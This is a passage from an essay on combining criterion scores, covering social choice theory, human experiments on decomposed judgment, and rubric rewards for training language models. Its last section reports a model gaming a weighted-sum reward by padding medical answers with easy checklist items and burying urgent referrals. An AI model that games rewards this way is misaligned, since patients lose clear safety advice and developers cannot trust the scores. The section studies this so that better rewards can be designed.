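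List thinks these hierarchies are defensible when people agree on which criterion matters most. Often they don't, and he cites research by Budge, Robertson and Hearl (1987) suggesting that parties in elections compete more over which issues matter than over the best position on each. A group can also split a decision and settle each issue separately. That works for some policies, but the same words determine whether a chatbot's reply is honest and whether it is kind, so the group can't accept its honesty and reject its kindness.

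*Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (List, 2004) shows that a range of acceptable rules appears only when scores are sufficiently comparable both between people and between criteria. A 7 for honesty from one rater should mean the same as a 7 from another, and without enough of this comparability, the conditions lead to a dictatorship of one person. Even a single rater's scores need to be comparable between criteria, or the conditions lead to one dominant criterion.

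Averaging assumes both kinds of comparability. Suppose rater 1 gives two outputs 9 and 3, while raters 2 and 3 each give them 5 and 6. The first output wins by an average of 6.3 to 5, although two of the three raters prefer the second. That result is reasonable if rater 1 really sees a much bigger difference between the outputs than the others do. But if rater 1 just uses more of the scale, the average gives rater 1 too much influence.

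### Weights from designers and from raters

The designer of an evaluation can set the weights directly. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each criterion has either a fixed weight for its type or a weight written into the rubric.

Writing a good rule by hand is difficult. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) gives the example of the AI conference AAAI 2013, whose organisers wanted "exciting but imperfect papers". They asked reviewers to score papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria and to give a "strong accept" to any paper with a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1s. A clearly written paper that was below average in every other respect could qualify. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

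Raters could instead state their own weights. This respects their values, but then an output's score depends on who reviews it. The philosopher Carole Lee calls this *commensuration bias* in peer review, where a novel paper may fail because its reviewers care more about experiments. People may also have no weights to state. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) describes an interview study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that no set of weights can express.

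### Learning the rule from overall verdicts

A third approach is to collect both criterion scores and overall verdicts and infer the rule that connects them. Noothigattu and colleagues did this with 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. Reviewers had scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10, and given an overall recommendation on the same scale. The method assumes only that a paper that scores at least as high as another on every criterion should get at least as high a recommendation. Among the rules that satisfy this, it finds the one with the smallest total error.

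The result depends on how one adds up the errors. Noothigattu and colleagues tested a family of methods against three requirements. If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the rule should give it too. If one paper's recommendations are at least as good as another's when both sets are sorted, the rule should not rate it lower. No reviewer should be able to pull the result closer to their own view by misreporting it. The only method in the family that meets all three adds up the absolute differences between the rule's recommendations and the reviewers'. Squaring the differences, as statisticians usually do, fails the third requirement. If two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, the squared method gives 0.5, and the first reviewer can raise that to 1 by reporting a 2.

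Noothigattu and colleagues then replaced each reviewer's recommendation with the one the learned rule gives for that reviewer's criterion scores, took the median for each paper, and accepted the same share of papers as the conference had. This selection overlapped with the real one by 79.2 percent, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have been rejected. They consider their selection better because it reflects the whole community's priorities, but they have no independent measure of the papers' quality to test that.

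Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that the proof assumes all reviewers give a paper identical criterion scores. Under that assumption the criterion scores have no effect on the result, which is the median recommendation. The median can also miss clear differences, since a paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 gets the same result as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8. Barceló and colleagues prove that any method that always rewards such an improvement, respects consensus and responds smoothly to small changes is open to manipulation. When reviewers disagree about the criteria, as the clinic raters do about fairness, the method of Noothigattu and colleagues is also no longer protected against manipulation, and a reviewer can gain a lot from a tiny misreport. The organisers of AAAI 2022 had nonetheless used the approach to find reviews whose recommendations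 didn't fit their own criterion scores. The objections matter less for this more modest use than for replacing the recommendations.

Kitch and Shah (2026) also learn a rule without assuming that it is a weighted sum. Their method penalises the rule for departing from the best weighted sum and chooses the size of the penalty by testing on held-out data, so the rule ends up close to a weighted sum only if the data support one. On 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel ratings with six criteria, such as cleanliness and location, the method reduced the error in predicting the overall rating to 0.217, from 0.245 with an ordinary weighted sum. Most of the remaining error was variation that no rule of this kind could predict from the six scores. The estimated avoidable error fell by 69 percent.

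The learned rule for hotels had diminishing returns. One terrible aspect of a stay lowered the rating a lot, while excellent service added little to the rating of an average stay. The pattern reversed in 75,859 reviews for the AI conference ICLR 2026. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to a paper's rating when its other scores were low and about 1.2 when they were high. Under a simplified model of acceptance, applying the community's rule to every review would have changed 16 percent of decisions. Kitch and Shah caution that area chairs make the real decisions, and that a reviewer may have a good reason, not covered by the criteria, to depart from the rule.

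They also compared people's rules with those of two older language models that had reviewed papers for ICLR 2024. GPT-4o's rule typically differed from the human one by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, and Llama 3.1 70b's by about 2.3 points. So an AI judge that scores each criterion sensibly may still combine the scores in a way people wouldn't.

If the true rule isn't a weighted sum, the fitted weights can mislead. Kitch and Shah prove that two criteria can get unequal weights even when the evaluators treat them identically. Suppose raters accept a reply only if it is both honest and kind. They see three replies that are honest but unkind, one that is kind but dishonest, and one that is both honest and kind. The best-fitting weighted sum (by least squares) gives honesty a weight of 1/7 and kindness 3/7. A developer reading those weights would think that kindness matters three times as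 much, but the weights differ only because the raters happened to see more unkind replies than dishonest ones.

Developers of rubrics for chatbots often learn weights from preferences between pairs of responses instead of from overall scores. The simplest method is logistic regression, which *PReMISE* (2026) uses to check how well a rubric matches people's choices. An AI judge scores both responses on each criterion, and the regression finds the weights that best predict which response people preferred. EcomWriteBench learns weights for each type of writing task from the preferences of people who work in retail, and keeps only the pairs with a clear preference. This makes the fit cleaner but presumably discards the pairs on which the retail workers were divided, which would reveal a disagreement about values.

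Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) learn the criteria as well as the weights in *Support Vector Rubrics*. A language model proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the other, and training on 36,591 pairs sets how much each criterion counts and for which prompts. On pairs that are hard to tell apart, an AI judge picked the right response 82.8 percent of the time with the learned criteria, 59.0 percent with criteria it wrote itself, and 83.1 percent with criteria that people had written for each case. On safety questions, its accuracy was 83.8 percent with the learned criteria and 92.5 percent with the human ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when a chatbot should refuse.

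When raters combine the criteria differently, a single learned rule may not match any rater's own rule. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore suggest learning separate rules for different groups of reviewers, but they leave open how to compute them efficiently.

### Outputs that nobody can judge as a whole

All these methods learn from overall verdicts that people have already given. They suit cases where such verdicts are expensive but possible to get. One of Kitch and Shah's examples is a questionnaire that stands in for a psychiatrist's diagnosis. But decomposed evaluation is most useful for outputs that are too long or too difficult for anyone to judge as a whole, and those outputs have no overall verdicts to learn from.

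The health service could learn a rule from small appointment plans that raters can read in full, then apply it to a national plan that they can't. This assumes that fairness and respect for wishes combine in the same way at both sizes. The hotel and conference results cast doubt on this, because people combined criteria quite differently in the two settings. People may forgive a few overridden wishes in one clinic's plan but see them as a policy in a national plan.

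The large plan may also have a pattern of scores that never came up among the small ones. Suppose raters gave an overall 3 to a plan with 2 for fairness and 2 for respect, and an overall 8 to a plan with 4 for both, but never saw a plan with 4 for fairness and 2 for respect. Kitch and Shah's method can only place that plan's rating between 3 and 8, so it picks the midpoint, 5.5. The raters were divided in the first place over whether fairness makes up for ignoring patients' wishes, and the 5.5 contains no information about that. A weighted sum would also produce a number, by assuming that the trade-off estimated elsewhere still holds.

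The health service can check a learned rule as long as raters can still judge some plans as a whole, so it should keep asking them to do that. For larger plans, it has to choose which smaller plans are similar enough to learn from, and that choice affects the weights much as specifying them directly would.

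## Experiments with human raters who judge parts or wholes

Terzopoulou and Endriss's case for dividing the premises among raters assumes that people judge more accurately when they have less to judge. To test this, researchers need experiments in which people judge both the parts of a question and the whole. They can count the errors if the question has a known answer. Otherwise, as with the clinic plan, they can only check whether people's ratings fit their other choices, or ask which procedure people think is right.

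### Estimating a number from its parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students to estimate quantities that could be checked against an almanac, such as the weight of tobacco that the United States produced in 1969. About half answered directly. The others answered smaller questions, such as what percentage of people smoked cigarettes and how many they smoked a day, and the researchers calculated the total from these answers. In 13 comparisons, the estimates built from smaller questions were significantly better nine times and worse once. On tobacco, 64 percent of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20 percent of the others. On the easiest question, the number of American families, the two methods did almost equally well.

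In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) then tested whether splitting helps only with large, unfamiliar numbers. They collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people, randomly assigned to the direct or the split version. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 2 means the estimate was double or half the true figure.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
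|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
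| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The last six quantities run into the millions or billions. Splitting improved the estimates for five of them, although the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. It made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities, and those of Argentine immigration became almost ten times worse.

Splitting a question works if each part is easier to estimate than the whole and if the errors on the parts aren't all in the same direction. If two parts are each estimated 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. People were as unsure about the parts of the Argentine question as about the total, so splitting only compounded their errors. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend first finding out how uncertain people are about the whole question, and splitting it only if they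 are very uncertain.

This advice favours decomposed evaluation for AI outputs that nobody can judge as a whole. But the connection rule in these experiments was arithmetic, so raters had no reason to disagree about it, and the researchers chose the sub-questions. In amplification, people have to think of the sub-questions themselves. Armstrong and colleagues asked 11 students to do that for two problems, and these students did worse than 11 others who were given a ready-made decomposition, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

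### Arguments judged one step at a time

In 2020, Ought tested whether a group of people can tell if an argument's conclusion is true when each of them sees only one step. For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, an expert on Ought's staff read the whole text and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined the steps.

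Some participants saw the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim and its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Ought combined the estimates for each step into one figure, passed the step if the figure was above a threshold, and accepted the claim only if every step passed. This is a premise-based procedure with an "and" rule. The participants who judged whether the subclaims supported the main claim were in effect voting on the connection rule.

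For comparison, other participants saw the main claim alone (depth 0) or the claim with a few quotes for and against it (depth 1). Across all three versions, Ought collected 2,722 judgments on the 49 trees that had at least four judgments for every step. Its accuracy figures for the two shallower versions are based on all 51 trees.

| | Depth 0: claim alone | Depth 1: claim and quotes | Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotes |
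|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Ought cared most about keeping false claims out, so for each depth it chose the settings that accepted the most true claims while more than 80 percent of the accepted claims were true. It chose them after seeing the data, which makes the results look better than they should. At depth 0, for example, the participants had no evidence to judge by and got only 20 of 51 claims right when they had to answer "true" or "false", yet the fitted settings got 55 percent right.

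Accuracy rose from 33 correct answers out of 51 at depth 1 to 34 out of 49 at depth 2. Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths really differ, and some participants at depth 2 also saw more text. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that people who see a little evidence do better than people who see none.

Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they thought most steps likely to be valid, even in arguments for false claims. Averaging their estimates would therefore have let more false claims through. The best setting at depth 2 used nearly the lowest estimate for each step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23 percent, so one firm doubter could get a claim rejected. This is close to requiring unanimity on each premise, which the accuracy model predicts will reject many true claims. Only one false claim passed, but 14 of the 24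 true claims failed. When Ought used the median estimate with a threshold of 75 percent, accuracy fell to 55 percent.

Some errors came from inferring the whole from its parts. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spreading. The main claim didn't follow from these, because the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, but participants missed this. The second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to consist of quotes.

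Other errors arose because the evidence was spread across the text. One review included a long paragraph about the small cruelties that a film's heroine suffers. According to Ought, the paragraph is positive as a whole, but no single sentence in it reveals much about the film's quality. Short quotes lose that overall impression. Similarly, a rater who checks an appointment plan clause by clause could miss that the whole plan treats patients as a nuisance.

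This experiment treated an expert's reading of the whole review as the correct answer. Ought later found that the truth of the main claim was ambiguous in 5 of the 12 cases in which participants had wrongly rejected a true claim under one of the experiment's settings. The experiment therefore measures how well people who see fragments can recover the verdict of someone who saw the whole review. The clinic plan would have several readers of the whole review with different verdicts, so there would be no single verdict to recover.

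### Translations marked error by error

People have judged machine translations both by their parts and as wholes. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. For both English to German and Chinese to English, it covered ten translations of the same news texts, some of them by human translators. Professional translators marked the errors in each segment and gave each error a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A major error counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1 point and a minor punctuation error for 0.1. Each segment's score was the average of three translators' totals.

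The competition had used overall scores from 0 to 100, given by crowd workers for Chinese to English and by a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. The resulting rankings had little in common with those from error marking, and for Chinese to English the two were negatively correlated. One human translation from Chinese ranked last of the nine that the competition scored, but second of ten under error marking.

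The raters differed as well as the method, so this is weaker evidence for judging parts than it looks. Freitag and colleagues therefore had a separate group of professionals give each segment an overall score from 0 to 6. Their rankings almost matched those from error marking. For English to German, one neighbouring pair swapped places, and for Chinese to English the only difference was a tie. Crowd workers who used the same scale ranked a machine translation from Chinese above both human ones. Most of the change in the rankings therefore came from using professionals, who ranked the translations similarly whether they judged parts or wholes.

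On individual segments, the professionals' overall scores and error marks agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues can't say which was right, because they treat error marking as the standard for measuring everything else. There is some reason to prefer error marking, since raters who must point to the faulty words are less likely to mark a translation down because it isn't literal, and they agree with one another more. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives pairwise agreement scores of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and describes these as significantly better than those for overall scoring methods.

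Error marking also showed where the professionals differed. For Chinese to English, the raters' total penalties ranged from 0.71 to 1.26 times the average, but their fluency penalties ranged from 0.57 to 1.95 times the average. For English to German, one rater often marked phrases as awkward and another rarely did. These differences look more like taste than mistakes by the raters, and they partly cancel out in the totals.

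Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. Neither criterion measures how much worse a major error is for a reader. The choice probably mattered little here, since ranking the translations by major errors alone, or by accuracy errors alone, gave almost the same order. The weight would matter more for an appointment plan that does well on fairness and badly on patients' wishes.

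### Sharing applicants among raters

An organisation with hundreds of job applicants can have each rater score a few applicants on every attribute, or score many applicants on one attribute. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) compares these arrangements for high-stakes selection, such as hiring and university admissions. In both, a fixed rule such as an average combines the attribute scores, so no rater gives an overall verdict.

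Their experiment with people tested only whether raters who see more applicants place each one more accurately. They told 200 online workers that 1,000 applicants had scores between 0 and 300, showed them either 5 or 20 of the scores, and asked them to place each score in one of five bands, each containing a fifth of the applicants. Workers were off by 0.84 bands on average when they saw 20 scores and by 1.14 when they saw 5. Always choosing the middle band would give an average error of 1.2, so seeing five scores barely helped.

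Placing a number is much easier than judging an essay or a plan, but raters who judge values also have to learn a scale. If rater 2 has seen only two appointment plans, the health service can learn little from his 7 out of 10 for fairness. Having him rate many plans on one criterion would help, but he would then never judge a whole plan.

Wang and colleagues showed by simulation that judging whole applicants is more efficient than judging their attributes separately. A rater who sees that an applicant is weak on one attribute can skip the others, and this loses little accuracy if the attributes are strongly correlated. Under the clinic's "and" rule it loses none, because a rater who finds the plan unfair already knows she will reject it. But she then doesn't answer the question about patients' wishes, so the health service couldn't use the premise-based procedure on her answers.

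Wang and colleagues also modelled two raters, one of whom is biased against a disadvantaged group that makes up half the applicants. If each rater judges half the applicants completely, the biased one does great harm to some members of the group and none to the rest. If each judges one attribute of every applicant, the biased rater harms every member of the group, but less severely. Suppose that every applicant is equally good on both attributes and that the biased rater gives the whole group zeros. Splitting the attributes then halves the group's scores, so its best member wins only if they are more than twice as good as the best applicant outside the group. Splitting the attributes therefore picks the best applicant more often than splitting the applicants only if the chance of such a lead is above one in four.

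The same calculation applies to a rater whose values are unusual but sincere. If the organisation splits the criteria among raters, that rater slightly influences every output. If it assigns whole outputs, the rater alone decides a few of them. Calling this influence "bias" assumes that someone knows the right scores.

### Ratings checked against the rater's own choices

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) compares overall ratings with ratings combined from judgments of separate features. Participants evaluated colleges in two studies and job applicants in a third. They rated each option overall, rated each of its features, and chose between options in pairs. Arkes and colleagues combined the feature ratings, using either equal weights or weights that participants had stated, and checked whether the overall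 or combined ratings better matched the order implied by the pairwise choices. They used participants' own choices as the test because nobody can look up which college is best for a particular student.

The separate ratings matched the choices better, but in the second study they did so for a set of 10 colleges and not for a set of 60. The separate ratings also followed the colleges' features more closely, though this is almost guaranteed when the score is a sum of ratings of those same features.

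Participants nonetheless preferred giving overall ratings in all three studies. Arkes and colleagues suspected that an overall rating lets people use criteria that appeal to them but that they shouldn't use, and designed the third study to test this. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant features of the applicants. That fits the suspicion, but people might also prefer overall ratings because they are quicker, or because separate ratings exclude relevant criteria missing from the list as well as improper ones.

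Of the studies that compare ratings of parts and wholes, this one comes closest to judgments about values, since it doesn't need a correct answer. One weakness is that it tests the ratings against pairwise choices, which are also overall judgments, so an improper criterion can affect them too. It also compares each participant's ratings with that participant's own choices, which leaves open what happens when people with different priorities have to produce one result.

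### Which procedure people choose

A few experiments have asked people how to resolve a doctrinal paradox. *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (Bonnefon, 2007) reported the answers of 1,092 people to a story about seven administrators who must decide whether to move an employee to a job that requires someone young and trilingual. Four think the employee is young and four think the employee is trilingual, but only two think both.

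When many people wanted the job, 50 percent of participants preferred the premise-based procedure, which gives the employee the job. When nobody wanted the job, only 35 percent preferred that procedure. If the second requirement was long experience in managing teams, which young people seldom have, the figures were 52 and 42 percent. Bonnefon's explanation is that people who doubt that anyone will meet both requirements settle for a candidate whom a majority judges to meet each requirement taken separately.

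Participants also found the conclusion-based procedure simpler. Perceived simplicity accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in their preferences, compared with 1.5 percent for whether the job was desirable. But Bonnefon didn't vary simplicity experimentally, so participants may have rated a procedure as simpler because they already liked it.

Bonnefon's two later experiments reversed the wording of the criteria. In the first, 260 people saw seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was competent and whether he was motivated, with the same pattern of votes as before. They later saw an identical table with the labels "incompetent" and "unmotivated". In the second, 244 other people answered questions with "or" in place of "and".

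| Question | Answer that favours the employee | Procedure that gives it | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he competent and motivated? | Yes | Premise-based | 61% |
| Is he incompetent and unmotivated? | No | Conclusion-based | 55% |
| Is he competent or motivated? | Yes | Conclusion-based | 57% |
| Is he incompetent or unmotivated? | No | Premise-based | 56% |

In all four cases, a modest majority chose whichever procedure favoured the employee, which suggests that many participants had no fixed view about procedures and cared more about the result. Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, interprets the pattern as a sensible wish to avoid the more worrying mistake, such as calling a competent person incompetent. He also reports that many people in pilot tests couldn't apply the premise-based procedure correctly when asked,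 so some choices may reflect confusion.

The questions in these experiments have no correct answer. The experiments test what people accept as a fair way to decide, which is what matters when raters disagree about values. They provide less evidence about what raters themselves would choose, because participants judged a table of other people's opinions and had no stake in the result. Participants always saw the positive wording first, which could have affected their second answers. It is also unclear whether people would be as lenient towards an AI system's plan as towards an employee.

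Research on juries gives a better reason to start from the premises. Bonnefon describes work by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983), in which juries that discussed the facts before the verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied. Careful juries may be more likely to begin with the facts, but Kameda (1991) controlled the order in an experiment with mock juries. Members who disagreed with the final decision accepted it more readily when their group had discussed the premises before members had committed to a verdict. The clinic raters might therefore accept a result they voted against more readily if they discussed fairness and patients' wishes before anyone announced a verdict. Raters who fill in forms alone have no such discussion, so counting their votes on the premises may not have the same effect.

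## Combining criterion scores when training and grading AI models

Training a chatbot takes far more scores than human raters could supply, so developers usually have a language model score the outputs against a rubric. A training run that samples 16 answers to each question and scores each one on seven or eight criteria needs about 120 scores per question. Most studies of how to combine these scores therefore use AI judges as the raters.

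These studies' findings about combining rules also apply to human graders, because a formula gives the same result for the same marks, whoever gave them. The studies' accuracy figures may not carry over, since AI judges misread criteria in their own ways and, as Kohli found, often make the same mistakes as one another. The studies also use one judge at a time during training, so they don't test what happens when raters disagree about values.

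### The weighted share of criteria met

The standard formula comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions whose answers a program often can't check. For each question, a larger model wrote a rubric with the help of a reference answer. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and the judge gives it a mark cⱼ, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. With k criteria, the reward is

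(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

This is the weighted share of criteria met. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between questions with long and short rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (apply the formula and recommend the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3.

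An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 81 percent. A short answer that only applies the formula and states the safe dose scores 2/5.3, or 38 percent. Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but the reward formula takes off only 19 percentage points for missing the safe dose.

### One verdict per criterion or one score for everything

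Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge marks each criterion separately and the formula above combines the marks. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. The implicit method doesn't require anyone to choose numerical weights, but it hides how the judge weighed the criteria.

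Explicit aggregation resembles the premise-based procedure, since a rule that the designer chose beforehand turns marks on the parts into a result. Implicit aggregation resembles the conclusion-based procedure, since the judge combines the parts privately and reports only the result. But the two pairs differ in three ways:

- With a single judge there are no majorities to clash, so the two kinds of aggregation can differ only if the judge combines the criteria by a different rule or marks them differently when it sees them together.
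- The clinic's connection rule is an "and" rule, whereas the reward is a weighted average, so the order of combining wouldn't matter for a panel that shared one set of weights and averaged its marks.
- A clinic rater can reject a plan for any reason, but an implicit judge has to score the answer against a rubric that somebody else wrote. A judge that scores answers without a rubric is closer to an overall verdict, and Gunjal and colleagues used one as a baseline.

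Implicit aggregation did best. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, the model trained with it scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than the one trained without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7 percent. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums give developers more control and are easier to interpret, but can be brittle.

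*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison on medical questions with a different small model, Qwen3-4B, using the same criteria for both methods. The model scored 34.9 on HealthBench after training with implicit aggregation and 32.1 with explicit aggregation. The researchers also measured *appropriateness*, using criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The gap was larger on this measure, at 36.7 for implicit and 26.0 for explicit aggregation, and both scores were below the untrained model's 54.1.

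### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Training on the weighted sum raised the HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text. In another case, the model advised calling 911 only after more than 2,000 characters.

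The weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. Deciding how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while a reminder to drink water takes almost none. If both criteria have the same weight, a model can get as many points for the reminder as for the decision. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, so the model learns to add easy material.

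Before training, the researchers checked this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more item from the checklist, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about one point, so noise in the judge's scores could explain the effects of the deletion and the added test. A model that dropped the key recommendation and named an extra item would still receive a higher reward.

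Giving critical criteria more weight did not fix the problem. In one variant, the researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria and gave no weight to formatting and duplicates, but appropriateness was still only 25.3. The bicarbonate question shows how this can happen. If the safe dose has a weight of 3 instead of 1, the long answer without it still scores higher (4.3/7.3, or 59 percent) than the short answer with it (4/7.3, or 55 percent). Shortening the answers didn't help either. A lower length limit cut them by 42 percent but left appropriateness at 27.1.

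With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. A model can meet many of the medical criteria just by mentioning something, without reasoning. A scientific criterion might require a derivation, which is harder to fake, though the model still gained by adding relevant but unrequested material. The researchers couldn't explain the improvement in writing.

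All of these scores come from AI judges. On the physicians' criteria, the main judge's agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable stand-in on average, though it did worse on complex responses. Two AI judges compared the medical answers without seeing any rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answers in 66 percent of the pairs it could decide, and the other in 94 percent. The same two judges disagreed sharply on the science answers, preferring the untrained model's 1 percent and 90 percent of the time, so the scientific result is much less certain.

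### Criteria that have to hold together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. For a medical emergency, these could be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group, and its score is the sum of the weights it earns.

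Grouping criteria changes how much each one adds to the score. Suppose a group has four criteria and the model meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Meeting the fourth then adds the group's weight to the score only 12.5 percent of the time (0.5³). If the model meets each of the first three 90 percent of the time, this rises to 73 percent. The model therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion on its own, and much more from meeting the last one missing from a nearly complete group.

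The full method, ProRubric, also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description with a failure clause. For example, a group doesn't count if the answer delays urgent care. Under this reward, adding an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points.

| How the reward combines the medical criteria | HealthBench score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
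| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for everything | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A strict "and" rule may not be what helps, since giving each group a mark from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail led to almost the same appropriateness, 36.3. In the better methods, no criterion earns points by itself. The judge reads a whole group, or the whole rubric, and decides how well the answer does on it, so each group gets something like its own overall verdict.

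None of the methods brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. One reason is that the group scores are still added together, so a model can make up for a failed group with the others, and ProRubric's answers were three times as long as the untrained model's. Putting all the criteria into one group prevents this, but it gave every answer the same reward in about two thirds of the sets that the model sampled for a question. The training method learns from differences between answers to the same question, so those sets contributed nothing to training. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, and only the rewritten groups did clearly better, recovering 7.5.

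Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, start from a different flaw in the weighted sum. Some criteria matter only if another one holds. A reply shouldn't earn credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. A weighted sum applies these criteria anyway, which Lv and colleagues call *false credit propagation*.

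Before training, Lv and colleagues draw up a graph that links each criterion to its conditions, the criteria it depends on. The judge's mark for a dependent criterion is lowered when its condition looks doubtful. If the mark is p and the condition's own adjusted mark is q, the new mark is p × (q + (1 − q)λ), where λ is the share of credit kept when the condition fails. They set λ at 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 when the condition decides whether the criterion applies at all. Suppose the judge gives a reply 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.2 for its facts. With a strong dependency, the 0.9 becomes 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32. If the facts had scored 0.9, it would be about 0.83.

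On three benchmarks, in medicine, writing and law, the method raised one small model's average score from 66.4 with a weighted sum to 72.6, and another's from 66.6 to 73.9. In 250 blind comparisons, people preferred its responses in 73 percent of the pairs that weren't ties. But writing the conditions into the text of the criteria and using the ordinary weighted sum, without the graph, achieved just over half of the gain in benchmark scores. It raised the two models' average from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the graph.

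Lv and colleagues also tried a strict version that removes a criterion's credit entirely when its condition fails. It did worse than the weighted sum, with averages of 64.0 and 64.1, whereas the strict groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* beat the sum. This is probably because the strict version acts on separate marks, so one wrong mark can cancel several correct ones, while a judge that reads a group makes a single decision.

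AI judges often mark individual criteria wrongly. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, planted a single flaw in otherwise correct responses and had two AI judges mark every criterion. The judges identified the failed criterion, with no false alarms, in only 27 and 34 percent of cases. Telling them which broader dimension each criterion belonged to raised this to 31 and 37 percent. Asking them to check the dimensions first, and the details only where they suspected a problem, usually made their marking worse, because they never went back to dimensions they had wrongly cleared. A debate that follows one line of argument is similarly vulnerable to an early mistake by the judge.

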